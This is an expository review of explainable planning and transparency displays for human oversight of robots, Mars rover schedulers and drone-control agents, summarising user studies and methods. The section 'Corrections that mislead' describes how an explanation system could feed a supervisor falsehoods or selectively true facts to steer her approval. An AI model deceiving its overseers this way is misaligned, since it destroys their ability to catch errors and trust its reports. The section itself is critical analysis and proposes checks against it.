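Participants had to plan how to deliver a package between two cities using trucks and aeroplanes. To be certain of what participants believed, the researchers gave them a faulty description of the problem. Half read that aeroplanes could fly between any two locations, when in fact they could fly only between hubs. The others read the wrong starting place for the package. Participants first had to produce a plan that worked under the faulty description. They then received a correction, answered seven questions about it and tried to repair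 their plan.

Half of the participants received the correction as text alone. The rest used VizXP, which showed the text with two diagrams. One was a simple map of the cities, vehicles and package, which changed as the plan advanced. The other was a row of actions with their required conditions above them, coloured to show which conditions were present, missing or wrong. Unlike Steamer's schematics, this diagram also marked the viewer's errors.

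| Measure | Diagrams and text (86 people) | Text only (83 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.02 |
| Repaired the plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time to repair it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

Only the difference in comprehension was statistically significant, and it was small. The 169 people in the table are those who passed the first task and the attention checks. The diagram group had used VizXP since the first task, so they may have understood the whole problem better before they received any correction. The gap in repairs was wider among participants with a background in computer science (79.3 against 58.5 per cent), but it was also not significant.

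Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still failed to repair their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors and conclude that the comprehension score is the better measure of understanding. But these people may have understood the correction and been unable to work out its consequences, which is the other gap between an overseer and a planner. If an overseer has to intervene, being able to repair the plan matters more than the comprehension score.

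An earlier project used model reconciliation to decide what to leave out of a diagram. Its agent, Mr.Jones, ran a meeting room at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. It used cameras and microphones to work out what the people in the room were doing, then planned how to help them. *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent* (Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues, 2017) describes a single screen that showed the camera pictures, the names of the people recognised, a word cloud of the conversation, and the probability that Mr.Jones assigned to each of nine possible activities, such as a guided tour. A button beside each activity brought up the evidence for it. A person who saw the wrong activity at the top could check whether the agent had misheard a word or misidentified someone.

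A companion program called Fresco drew the agent's plans. Even a moderately large plan has too many preconditions and effects to fit legibly in a diagram, so Fresco treated the viewer as a supervisor who knows only the goal. This supervisor's model has no conditions on actions and no facts about the starting state. The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of conditions that makes the plan optimal when added to this model, and Fresco greyed out the rest. In one plan for a group decision, it greyed out 11 of 30 conditions.

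The researchers demonstrated both displays but did not test them on users. Fresco's method also has the weakness of minimally complete explanations. The diagram marks a condition as unimportant if it has no bearing on the current plan, but that condition may become important as soon as someone changes the plan.

### When nobody knows what the supervisor believes

Every method so far starts from a description of the supervisor's beliefs. Rescue teams can begin with a shared floor plan, and Kumar and colleagues introduced the false beliefs themselves, but most robots have no comparable way to get this description. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that robots helping people at home will have one, because people don't want to write out everything they believe about a room such as their kitchen.

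If the robot is unsure what its supervisor believes, it can give an explanation that works for several possible sets of beliefs. Suppose there is an even chance that the supervisor has already heard about the shortcut on C. The explanation with two facts will then succeed half the time, and adding the locked door makes it succeed in either case. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) handle finer degrees of uncertainty by giving each statement in the person's model a weight. If "A is open" has a weight of 2 and nothing else in the model affects it, its probability is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent. Their program looks for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable in the person's model and conflicts with that model as little as possible. They tested it on computational benchmarks, so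 it is still unclear how to get accurate weights for a real person.

A supervisor's question can also reveal what she doesn't know. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) assumes that the person has a version of the robot's model with some details missing. In its example, a Mars rover returns to its lander before it collects a rock. A newcomer asks why it did not drive straight to the rock, which suggests that she has not considered the battery, so she needs to hear that sampling requires a charge above 75 per cent. An engineer asks why the rover did not recharge from its solar panels on the way. He already knows about the battery and needs to hear that the panels are switched off.

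This inference is possible because plans that would fail in reality appear to work when a person's model leaves out a condition. The program restores missing details until the suggested alternative fails. If any of five details may be missing, there are up to 32 possible simplified models. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, but a faster approximate method gives good results. The paper also extends the basic method to people who are mistaken as well as uninformed.

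The 2026 assistive-robotics system gives a language model the user's question and the robot's stored knowledge of objects and surroundings, and the language model predicts where the user's beliefs differ from that knowledge. No one has to write down what the user believes, and the system can correct a belief about the world even when no one has asked whether a plan is optimal. If the prediction is wrong, however, the system may correct something the user never believed and leave her actual mistake uncorrected.

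The robot's model may also be wrong, as it was when nobody had told the hospital robot that the lift had been repaired. A supervisor who accepts such a robot's correction gives up a true belief. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) separates what is true from what the agent and the user each believe, so that the user can correct the agent. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side can raise a discrepancy, on the grounds that neither is likely to start with a complete model. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, argue that a robot should also add explanations to its own knowledge once people have confirmed them.

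### When the robot and the supervisor lack a common vocabulary

The correction "Route A is blocked" is useful because the robot's model and the supervisor's both contain routes and blockages. A learned agent's network may contain nothing that corresponds to routes or blockages. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that such an agent could learn to translate its internal representation into terms it shares with the user.

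If a rescue robot has learned to navigate from camera images, its developers might ask supervisors to label pictures as "locked door" or "loose rubble", then use the labels to train a classifier to recognise each concept. They could then run the robot in simulation, with and without a locked door, and measure how the door affects its progress. This would give them a small symbolic model of that part of the task, which they could use to produce corrections in the supervisor's words. The classifier may mislabel a jammed door, and a few dozen simulated runs may miss a rare effect, so an explanation built this way should come with an estimate of its reliability. Sreedharan and colleagues devote part of their book to this subject.

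Even a reliable translation describes only how the task works. The agent may have acted for some other reason, as the hospital robot did when it responded to the warning board. Model reconciliation cannot detect this without an accurate model of the agent.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) considers model reconciliation for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The design surrounds the agent with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. To find out what influenced a decision, it alters the network's inputs and observes what changes. Unlike a model of the task, this test examines the agent's own behaviour. However, the paper concedes that the list of influential features may suit an expert inspecting the agent offline better than an ordinary user trying to understand it during an interaction.

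### Corrections that mislead

The equation that defines an explanation does not require the explanation to be true. A separate rule requires each correction to bring the supervisor's model closer to the robot's, and a programmer could delete that rule without changing the rest of the search. In the building with four routes, a search for the shortest explanation would then choose one false statement over two true ones. If the supervisor believed that route B had a cost of 9, she would prefer it to route A, at 10, and would need no other correction.

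True statements can also mislead the supervisor. Suppose someone who wants the robot to take C for their own reasons tells her only that A is blocked. She will compare C at 14 with B at 17 and approve C, unaware that B is really 12. The compromise plan above included the same message, where it spared her a fact. Whether the message is considerate or manipulative depends on why the sender left out the correction about B and whether she had agreed to be told less than the full comparison.

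A program needs an estimate of someone's beliefs to correct them efficiently, and it can use the same estimate to work out which falsehood will be most effective. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their book, which has a chapter on concealment and deception, with sections on when an agent should lie and how it could. They doubt whether people want AI systems to tell even white lies.

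The user studies would not have revealed false corrections. Participants judged plans against the robot's map, so if the robot had invented rubble in corridor A, a participant would have reached the wrong conclusion even with sound reasoning. She might also have found the explanation clear and trusted the robot more. A faulty sensor could cause the same error unintentionally.

The supervisor therefore needs evidence that does not come from the robot's planning model, such as a photograph of the rubble or a report from someone in the corridor. She can also ask about routes the explanation leaves out. If she had asked why the robot did not take route B, an honest answer would have had to include that route's true cost.

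## The Mars 2020 rover's scheduler and the question why not

The operators of NASA's Perseverance rover send it instructions for one or more sols (Martian days) at a time. Scientists and engineers request drives, photographs, measurements and rock samples, but the scheduling program sometimes cannot fit one of them in. Every ordinary request is mandatory, so if a drilling session is missing from the schedule, the operators have to find out why and what they could change. Like the rescue supervisor asking about route B, they want to know why the program did not do something.

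*COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes how people and software divide the work. Operators use a planning tool, also called COCPIT, to choose the activities and set limits on each one. A second program, Copilot, then works out exact start times and adds periods of heating and sleep. When the mission began, operators set a precise time for each main activity, and Copilot checked that those times would work. The tool also lets operators set only the limits that matter, for example that photographs of the rover's new surroundings must follow a successful drive and end at least an hour before sunset. This gives Copilot more freedom to build an efficient schedule but makes the schedule harder to predict.

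### How the scheduler places activities

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes the rover's scheduler and Crosscheck, a tool that explains the scheduler's results. The scheduler takes activities in order of priority, looks for a time for each, and never moves one it has already placed. A program that revised its earlier choices might fit more in, but it would take too long on the rover, where the scheduler runs several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop. Copilot runs on fast computers on Earth but uses the same method, so that operators get used to how the rover will schedule.

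For each constraint on an activity, the scheduler first finds the stretches of time in which the constraint would hold for the activity's whole duration. Agrawal and colleagues call these valid intervals. The constraints cover permitted start times, activities that must come first, shared equipment such as the arm, the state of the rover, data storage and radio contact with orbiters. The scheduler can place the activity only where valid intervals for all the constraints overlap. Suppose an imaging session may start between 13:00 and 14:00 but has to follow a drive that ends at 14:20. The rover could meet either constraint alone, but no start time satisfies both.

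If the intervals do overlap, the scheduler adds the heating and waking time that the activity needs and checks whether there is enough energy. The rover's power source runs constantly but supplies less than the rover uses when awake, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. Motors and instruments must be warm before use, and warming them takes longer in the colder parts of the day. An activity that uses little energy itself can therefore fail the energy check because its heater uses too much.

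For each scheduled activity, Crosscheck shows the valid intervals and the schedule as it stood when the scheduler reached that activity. An operator who wonders why a panorama starts at four in the afternoon could see that a higher-priority activity was using the camera mast until then.

### How Crosscheck finds the cause of a failure

When a scheduler puts an activity at an impossible time, the operator can usually see from its position which constraint is missing. She has much less information when the scheduler leaves an activity out. MAPGEN, a program for the earlier Mars Exploration Rovers, let users drag an activity as far as its earliest or latest possible start, but did not show them why it could not produce the schedule they wanted.

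Crosscheck first finds the point in the priority order at which the activity stopped fitting. Suppose drilling is fortieth in the order. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only the first 20 activities and then tries to add drilling. If drilling fits, the conflict arises later, so the next trial uses 30 activities; otherwise it uses 10. Finding this point takes about six runs. The operator can then ignore every activity after it, because changing those activities would not make room for drilling.

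Drilling may depend on an earlier activity that puts the arm in the right position, and a trial without that activity would fail simply because it was missing. Crosscheck therefore leaves out such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it. The halving method assumes that once an activity stops fitting, it will not fit again as the list grows. That may not always hold. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) notes that activities can share heating, so adding one can reduce the energy another needs. In such a case, Crosscheck could miss the earliest conflict.

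The tool then looks for the smallest set of constraints that conflict. It checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three. Seven kinds of constraint make 127 possible combinations, but in realistic plans Agrawal and colleagues never found a smallest conflict involving more than three constraints. An operator might read that none of an activity's permitted start times fall after its prerequisite. She can then widen the permitted times or move the prerequisite. She might also read that an activity needs the drill stowed and that nothing earlier in the plan stows it.

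An energy shortage rarely has a single cause, so Crosscheck explains one by listing every use of energy up to a chosen moment, largest first. In one published example, heating the wheels and the arm used over nine tenths of the listed energy, so moving the drive to a warmer hour might have freed more energy than cutting several small activities. The 2020 version of the list could mislead because it included activities from before the battery was last full, which cannot have caused a later shortage.

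Crosscheck's explanations are more faithful than most explanations of plans because it reruns the scheduler and reports the intervals the scheduler computed. It can therefore describe the order in which the scheduler made its choices as well as the facts it used, but it cannot check whether those facts are correct.

### What operators have used since landing

During development, operators met weekly to build plans and diagnose failures with Crosscheck. The tool's short notes were usually enough for them to tell what to change. They found terms such as "valid interval" unfamiliar, and they needed to know about the priority order to understand everything on the screen. This feedback is encouraging, but the developers collected it informally and without a comparison group.

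Perseverance landed in February 2021. By March, Copilot was scheduling sleep and heating for daily operations, and Crosscheck was part of the ground system, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). In February 2025, *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) still included Crosscheck among the ground tools, describing it as a way to find out on Earth that an activity will not fit.

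By then the rover had been making its own schedules since October 2023. It reschedules when, for example, an activity fails or ends early. Chien counts 10,688 scheduling runs over 656 sols up to 25 September 2025, or about 16 a sol. People cannot check each schedule before the rover acts on it. Crosscheck explains the schedule made on Earth, and Connell and colleagues warn that the one made on Mars can differ greatly from it. Their team therefore built other tools that use the rover's data to reconstruct what it did. The operators now approve a set of constraints that govern many schedules, much as the pharmacist must decide whether the hospital robot can run unattended.

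The change took a long time. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a first stage in which activities could start early or late but had to keep their order, and a second in which the rover could reorder them and add optional ones. More than 150 staff took a training course of over ten hours. Waldram attributes the operators' trust to growing familiarity with constraints, checks on the ground model, and visible savings of time and energy. Connell and colleagues say that earning that trust and getting agreement on the new process were often harder than writing the software.

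Chien reports that anomalies never forced the mission back to the old method, and that in an informal analysis 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the rover's work. Planning shifts averaged 6.5 hours, against a goal of five. These figures don't separate the effect of Crosscheck from that of the scheduler, the training or the other tools.

The anomaly reports also show the limits of explaining a schedule from its constraints. Waldram counts 25 reports related to the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. One contributing cause was an error in the ground model about which activities could run at the same time, and an explanation derived from that model would have repeated the error.

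### Answering a question by planning again

Crosscheck's search for the failing step depends on a scheduler that works through a fixed order. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, propose a method that works with many kinds of planner. The method turns the user's question into a constraint, makes a new plan that obeys the constraint, and compares that plan with the original.

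In a study of what people ask about plans, 15 participants watched videos of plans from three settings and asked 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, five were "how" questions and six were "what" questions. Seven contrastive forms covered 151 of the 168.

| Question about the plan | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 | Leave out A |
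| Why is A used at this point rather than B? | 35 | Use B at this point |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | Include A |
| Why does A not come before (or after) B? | 10 | Put A before (or after) B |
| Why is A outside this time window? | 6 | Allow A only inside the window |
| Why is A at this time rather than earlier or later? | 6 | Move A by at least a stated amount |
| Why is A not in this time window? | 2 | Include A inside the window |

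Of the remaining 17, six were about matters outside the plan, such as the animation, and the rest were the "how" and "what" questions. The study was small, and its hypothesis concerned people who already know the planning model well, so newcomers may ask other things. Krarup and colleagues mention a project to automate drilling in which users first asked about the whole model, and asked about particular actions only once they trusted it.

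If Π is the original planning model and φ is the constraint, the new model is Π × φ. Every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ. To require drilling, for instance, a programmer can add "drilling done" to the goals and make drilling the only action that achieves it. The constraint can apply to the whole plan, whereas an inserted action, as in the hospital robot's case, fixes only one step. The user can look at the new plan, add or remove constraints and ask again.

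If the original plan was the best possible, the new plan cannot be better. Planners often return a good plan rather than the best one, though. If the new plan is better, the user has found an improvement, and the correct answer to "why not?" is that the planner didn't find it.

The method only requires the user and the planner to share names for the actions and objects, whereas model reconciliation needs a description of the user's beliefs. Each question requires at least one further planning run, which can take as long as the original or longer. No algorithm can solve every planning problem that involves numerical quantities, and even solvable ones may exceed the available time or memory. If a run produces no plan, the user cannot tell whether her alternative is impossible or the planner failed to find it. Krarup and colleagues built a working version and report that a second user study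 demonstrated its benefits.

### Why not drilling?

Suppose a rover has 100 units of energy for the day. Driving uses 60 and is worth 8 points to the scientists, a panorama uses 30 and is worth 3, and drilling uses 45 and is worth 5. The scheduler chooses driving and the panorama. When an operator asks why it left out drilling, the program searches for the best plan that includes it.

| Activities | Energy | Value |
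|---|---|---|
| Driving and panorama (original plan) | 90 | 11 |
| Panorama and drilling (best with drilling) | 75 | 8 |
| Drilling alone | 45 | 5 |
| Driving and drilling | 105 | over budget |
| All three | 135 | over budget |

The answer is that including drilling would reduce the day's value from 11 to 8. Given these figures, that is a sound reason to prefer the original plan, but the operator still has to compare the plans to see that the value drops because drilling leaves too little energy for the drive.

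The answer depends on figures that may be wrong. If drilling really uses 40 units, it fits alongside driving, and together they are worth 13. The other energy figures may be wrong too. Agrawal and colleagues cite data from an earlier rover, Curiosity, whose activities finished on average 28 per cent sooner than predicted. If all three activities used 28 per cent less energy, they would need 97.2 units in total, and the rover could do them all. The values may also be wrong. If the scientists would actually give drilling 9 points, the panorama and drilling together are worth 12, more than the original plan.

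The comparison also does not show how the program chose its plan. One scheduler might have checked all eight possible combinations. Another might have worked like Copilot and placed driving first, which left 40 units, too few for drilling. Both schedulers return the same plan here, and replanning gives the same answer for both. With the second scheduler, however, it would help the operator to know that drilling no longer fit once driving was scheduled. Dropping the panorama would not help, but placing drilling before driving would produce the other plan.

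Checking every combination is easy with three activities, but Perseverance carried out about 31 activities per plan on average, according to Chien's totals. That many activities make over two billion combinations, even without considering start times, and more than a billion of them include any given activity. A practical planner has to skip most of them, so the operator also needs to know whether the alternative the planner found is the best possible or only the best of those it checked.

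### When the alternative has no plan

The operator might reply that she wants both driving and drilling. No plan can include both, because together they need 105 units. A program can easily show this when there are so few possibilities, but showing that no plan exists is much harder for hybrid systems, in which quantities such as charge or temperature change continuously while the machine switches between modes.

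*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* applies replanning under a constraint to hybrid systems, in a framework that first appeared in 2020. The framework covers several of the same questions and adds others, such as why the plan uses an action so many times and whether the plan could be shorter. To answer a question about length, the program repeatedly tightens the time limit and replans, halving the range each time, so one question can take many runs.

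When a run fails, the program tries to prove that no plan exists within a set number of steps. It calculates which states the system could reach within that limit, with a small numerical tolerance. If none of them meets the goal, only a longer plan could succeed.

The thesis also describes ways to explain why a problem has no solution. One technique looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. In the rover example, the set contains only the budget of 100, the 60 for driving and the 45 for drilling, not the panorama. Like Crosscheck's smallest conflict, this set shows the operator where a change could help. Another technique narrows down where planning fails by dividing the problem at points that every plan would have to pass through. The evaluations used models such as a car, a generator and a warehouse,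 and measured the programs' results and running times, which don't show how well an operator would understand the answers.

### Why is this action in the plan?

Almost half of the questions in the study by Krarup and colleagues asked why the plan included an action. A program can often answer by tracing the chain from the action to the goal, as with the hospital robot's stop at the charger, without planning again. Each step in the chain is a causal link between an action that makes a condition true and a later action that needs it. For example, the rover heats its arm at ten o'clock so that it can then drill. Crosscheck's message about the unstowed drill identifies a missing link, where an activity needs a condition that nothing before it supplies.

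A chain of causal links shows what an action contributes to the plan, but not that the plan needs it. The arm might have been warm enough by noon without a heater. To test this, the program has to ban the heating and plan again. If it finds a plan that drills at noon, the operator can compare the later start with the energy saved. If there is no such plan, the heating was necessary. Tracing causal links is quicker and suits an operator who doesn't know what the heater is for, while replanning suits one who suspects that the rover could manage without it.

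### A case in which explanations did not clearly help

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) combines both kinds of reasons in explanations for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. These are programs that choose actions using stored beliefs, goals and rules for achieving each goal. The rules form a tree, with a goal at the top, alternative ways of achieving it below, and actions at the ends of the branches.

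In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can use the kitchen, which requires a staff card, visit the office of a colleague called Ann, or pay at a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it fetched the card, it gives six reasons:

- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
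- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program keeps only two reasons: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The program drops everything the two options have in common. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about an earlier action if that had puzzled them. If the person names no alternative, the program keeps every reason that bears on any alternative the agent could have taken.

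The basic method takes beliefs and goals from the tree that controls the agent, but infers preferences from the agent's choice. If kitchen and shop coffee were both available and the agent chose kitchen coffee, the explanation is that it preferred kitchen coffee. The explanation would be the same if the agent had chosen at random, and an overseer who relied on it would wrongly expect the agent to choose consistently. Winikoff notes that adding information about what the agent values would give more precise reasons.

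Tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees confirmed that contrastive answers were significantly shorter than full ones. Winikoff then tested the explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers, and that these led to higher trust, a stronger sense of understanding and more confidence that the system was correct. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

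This result counts against the assumption that more explanation is always safer, at least for agents whose behaviour people can already follow. Ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether explanations helped anyone catch a mistake, or would help an operator find the constraint that kept drilling out of the schedule.

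## Drone missions and air traffic: displays for operators at work

An operator directing several drones, boats and ground vehicles has to accept or reject a plan during the mission, while messages keep arriving. A rover team has hours to find out why drilling is missing from tomorrow's schedule, but the operator has little time to query the planner, so designers try to put the answers on the screen before she asks.

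### Intent, reasons and expected outcomes

Many of these displays follow a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. They sort this information into three levels, adapted from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next.

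| Level | What the operator learns | Examples on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, its goal and the action it proposes | A dashed route on a map, which turns solid when the operator confirms it; gauges for speed and fuel |
| 2 | The reasons for the plan and the limits on it | Icons that are larger for vehicles that can arrive sooner; blocks for the fuel each task will use |
| 3 | The expected outcome and how uncertain it is | A timeline of each vehicle's tasks; a wider band around a route the vehicle may not follow exactly |

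When the agent passes over the vehicle nearest to the target, the operator will naturally ask, "why not that one?" In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, the opacity of each icon shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task, so the operator can see at a glance if the nearest vehicle has the wrong equipment. The design also has fuel blocks that turn red where a plan would take a vehicle below its required reserve. The operator can use both displays to answer a contrastive question without another planning run.

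Uncertainty is harder to draw. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but looks fivefold when expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest using ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities. They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. This advice is more doubtful for oversight, because an operator whose job is to catch failures may need to see a 10 per cent chance of failure, even though it is equivalent to a 90 per cent chance of success.

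In Endsley's theory each stage builds on the one before, but the levels of a display are more independent. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Nobody had tested that suggestion when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the experiments for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

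The model is meant to make operators' trust match the agent's reliability, which sometimes means lowering that trust. An operator who learns that an agent is working from an old weather report, for example, should trust it less. An experiment on the model therefore has to include some bad advice from the agent.

### Choosing plans for several vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), college students played an operator who sent unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display, and the preferred plan was wrong in three of each eight.

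The simplest version showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The fullest version also showed the agent's uncertainty by making the relevant wedge and vehicle icon transparent and adding a sentence such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

| Display | Accepted the preferred plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
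|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The percentages for the two fuller displays come from Bhaskara's review, and those for the simplest follow from the gains it reports. An operator who accepted every preferred plan would be right five times out of eight. At these rates, the average operator would do little better with the simplest display, which showed only plans, and would be right about 5.5 times. That rises to 6.4 times with reasons and 6.9 with uncertainty as well. Reasons helped people judge both good and bad plans. The information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with bad ones, though participants still accepted nearly one bad plan in five.

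Response times and workload did not rise when the display showed more information. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, but their trust in its analysis of information did not change. This steady trust in its analysis was reasonable, because the supporting information displayed was always accurate. The agent went wrong only because it lacked facts that the participants had from intelligence reports or the commander's stated intent.

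The result is therefore good evidence about one kind of failure, in which the agent lacks relevant information, as the hospital robot did when nobody had told it that the lift was working again. The experiment did not test whether people would notice if a display misreported the facts or the agent's reasoning.

### Uncertainty in later experiments

The fullest display in that study added information about both outcomes and uncertainty, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two separated. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review by Chen's group, reports that performance was again best when the display included uncertainty and that workload did not rise, but that people took significantly longer to decide this time. Bhaskara, working from an early report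 of the replication, notes that the report gave no statistical test of the differences in accepting good plans, and that participants rated the version with uncertainty the least usable.

Other studies found no benefit from showing uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues simulated a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. They paused the simulation to ask participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display added projected outcomes to the robot's reasons. Marking the uncertain parts did not improve their answers further. These participants only monitored the robot and had no plan to accept or reject, so they may have had less use for information about uncertainty.

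*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, published in 2024, reports a similar split in a decision task. People used the automation's advice more accurately when they could see more of its basis, but information about its confidence did not help. The kind of uncertainty displayed may matter, because an operator warned that fog might affect speed knows which fact to check, while one given only a general statement of confidence has to guess.

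### When people can see the mistake and still agree

The newest of these experiments gave participants a way to find errors in the agent's calculation. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, people chose between two vehicles for each of 150 missions. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and the importance of each factor changed from mission to mission. Symbols on a map marked conditions, such as rain, that would alter a vehicle's scores. A program called the Recommender suggested one of the two vehicles and was wrong on a fifth of the missions.

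With low transparency, participants saw how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. With high transparency, they also saw its calculated scores as bars. Symbols above each bar showed the conditions it had counted, and a green border marked the better score. When the Recommender failed to count a condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the graph.

Suppose fuel has most of the weight, lower scores are better, and vehicle 1 scores 30 against 35 for vehicle 2. Rain on vehicle 1's route should raise its score to 40, making vehicle 2 the better choice. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, its graph still shows 30 against 35, with a green border around vehicle 1. The graph accurately shows the calculation, but on its own it could easily persuade an operator to choose the wrong vehicle. To catch the error, the operator has to look back at the map, find the rain on the route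 and notice that the graph has no symbol for it.

Participants in this study decided faster with high transparency, but not more accurately. The green borders may partly explain this, since they let people see the Recommender's preference without checking how the system reached it.

Tatasciore and colleagues let participants in one condition choose high or low transparency for each mission, hoping that people would read the extra information more carefully if they had asked for it. Participants chose high transparency on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. Telling them that a mistake would cost more of their bonus did not change how often they chose it, and having the choice did not improve their decisions. An operator can therefore leave an explanation closed on the missions where an error would do most harm, as the rescue supervisors did when they failed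 to notice that a plan was puzzling.

This null result contrasts with a larger body of work by the same group. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their experiments with the task, higher transparency improved accuracy, shortened decisions, reduced perceived workload and raised trust. The pooled result is better evidence of an average benefit than any single study, although it comes from one kind of task. Despite this average benefit, Tatasciore and colleagues describe some experiments, as does *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which more transparency made people more willing to agree with the automation, including when it was wrong.

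### Trust, workload and time

A series of experiments by Wright and colleagues shows how trust and performance can diverge. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages. A program called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. Some participants received only the recommendation. Others also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group received the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report it was based on, such as one hour.

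In the experiment where participants knew little about the alternative route, showing only the reason reduced uncritical acceptance and improved their choices. Adding the age of the report returned performance to about the level of the group given no reason. A fog report's age is relevant because the fog may have cleared, but participants had to work out for themselves what an hour implied. Those who saw only the reason trusted RoboLeader less than those who also saw the report's age, and Bhaskara records that they gave the lowest usability ratings of the three groups. A designer who chose between these displays based on users' trust or preference would therefore have rejected the one that worked best.

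In a second experiment, participants received information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasons then helped little, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who had scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. Someone who can already compare the routes needs the program's reasons less, but may still take them as a sign that the program has checked the routes.

Systematic reviews are more favourable overall. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Slightly over half were military, and only two came from civil aviation. The review reports a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without extra mental workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. It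 draws no such conclusion for people who only monitor. Bhaskara's earlier review of five studies found that adding reasons generally helped, but adding information beyond the reasons helped only sometimes.

Most studies that report no extra workload asked participants to rate their own workload afterwards. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention one experiment in which participants' pupil size, a physical sign of mental effort, suggested that they were working harder. Chen's group describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues on a different task, classifying targets. People classified more accurately when they could see how reliable the sensors were, but they decided more slowly and reported more workload.

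Better design can reduce the load, up to a point. One team combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust into a single icon that an operator could take in at a glance. Chen and colleagues object that there are too many combinations to remember, and that two icons with different meanings may look almost the same.

Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency does not seem to offset the difficulty of time pressure. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report, distinguishes a display that keeps operators informed in real time from an explanation of how a system reached its decision. Its committee expected people in fast-moving operations to depend mainly on the display. It expected explanations to help more with their mental models, and so with later decisions. The report also cites a more pessimistic view, that operators in demanding conditions will be too busy to evaluate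 the system and should learn how it works in training, briefings and debriefings.

These findings show that more transparency is not always better. Reasons usually help people judge a proposal if they can interpret the reasons quickly and have something to check them against. The experiments that showed the largest benefit met both conditions.

### Drawing the safe manoeuvres in air traffic control

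Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft apart, usually by at least five nautical miles horizontally in much of the airspace away from airports. When two aircraft at the same altitude are on course to come closer than that, the controller changes the heading, speed or altitude of one of them. A program can propose a turn and list the reasons for it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed a different aid, the solution-space diagram, which shows the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict.

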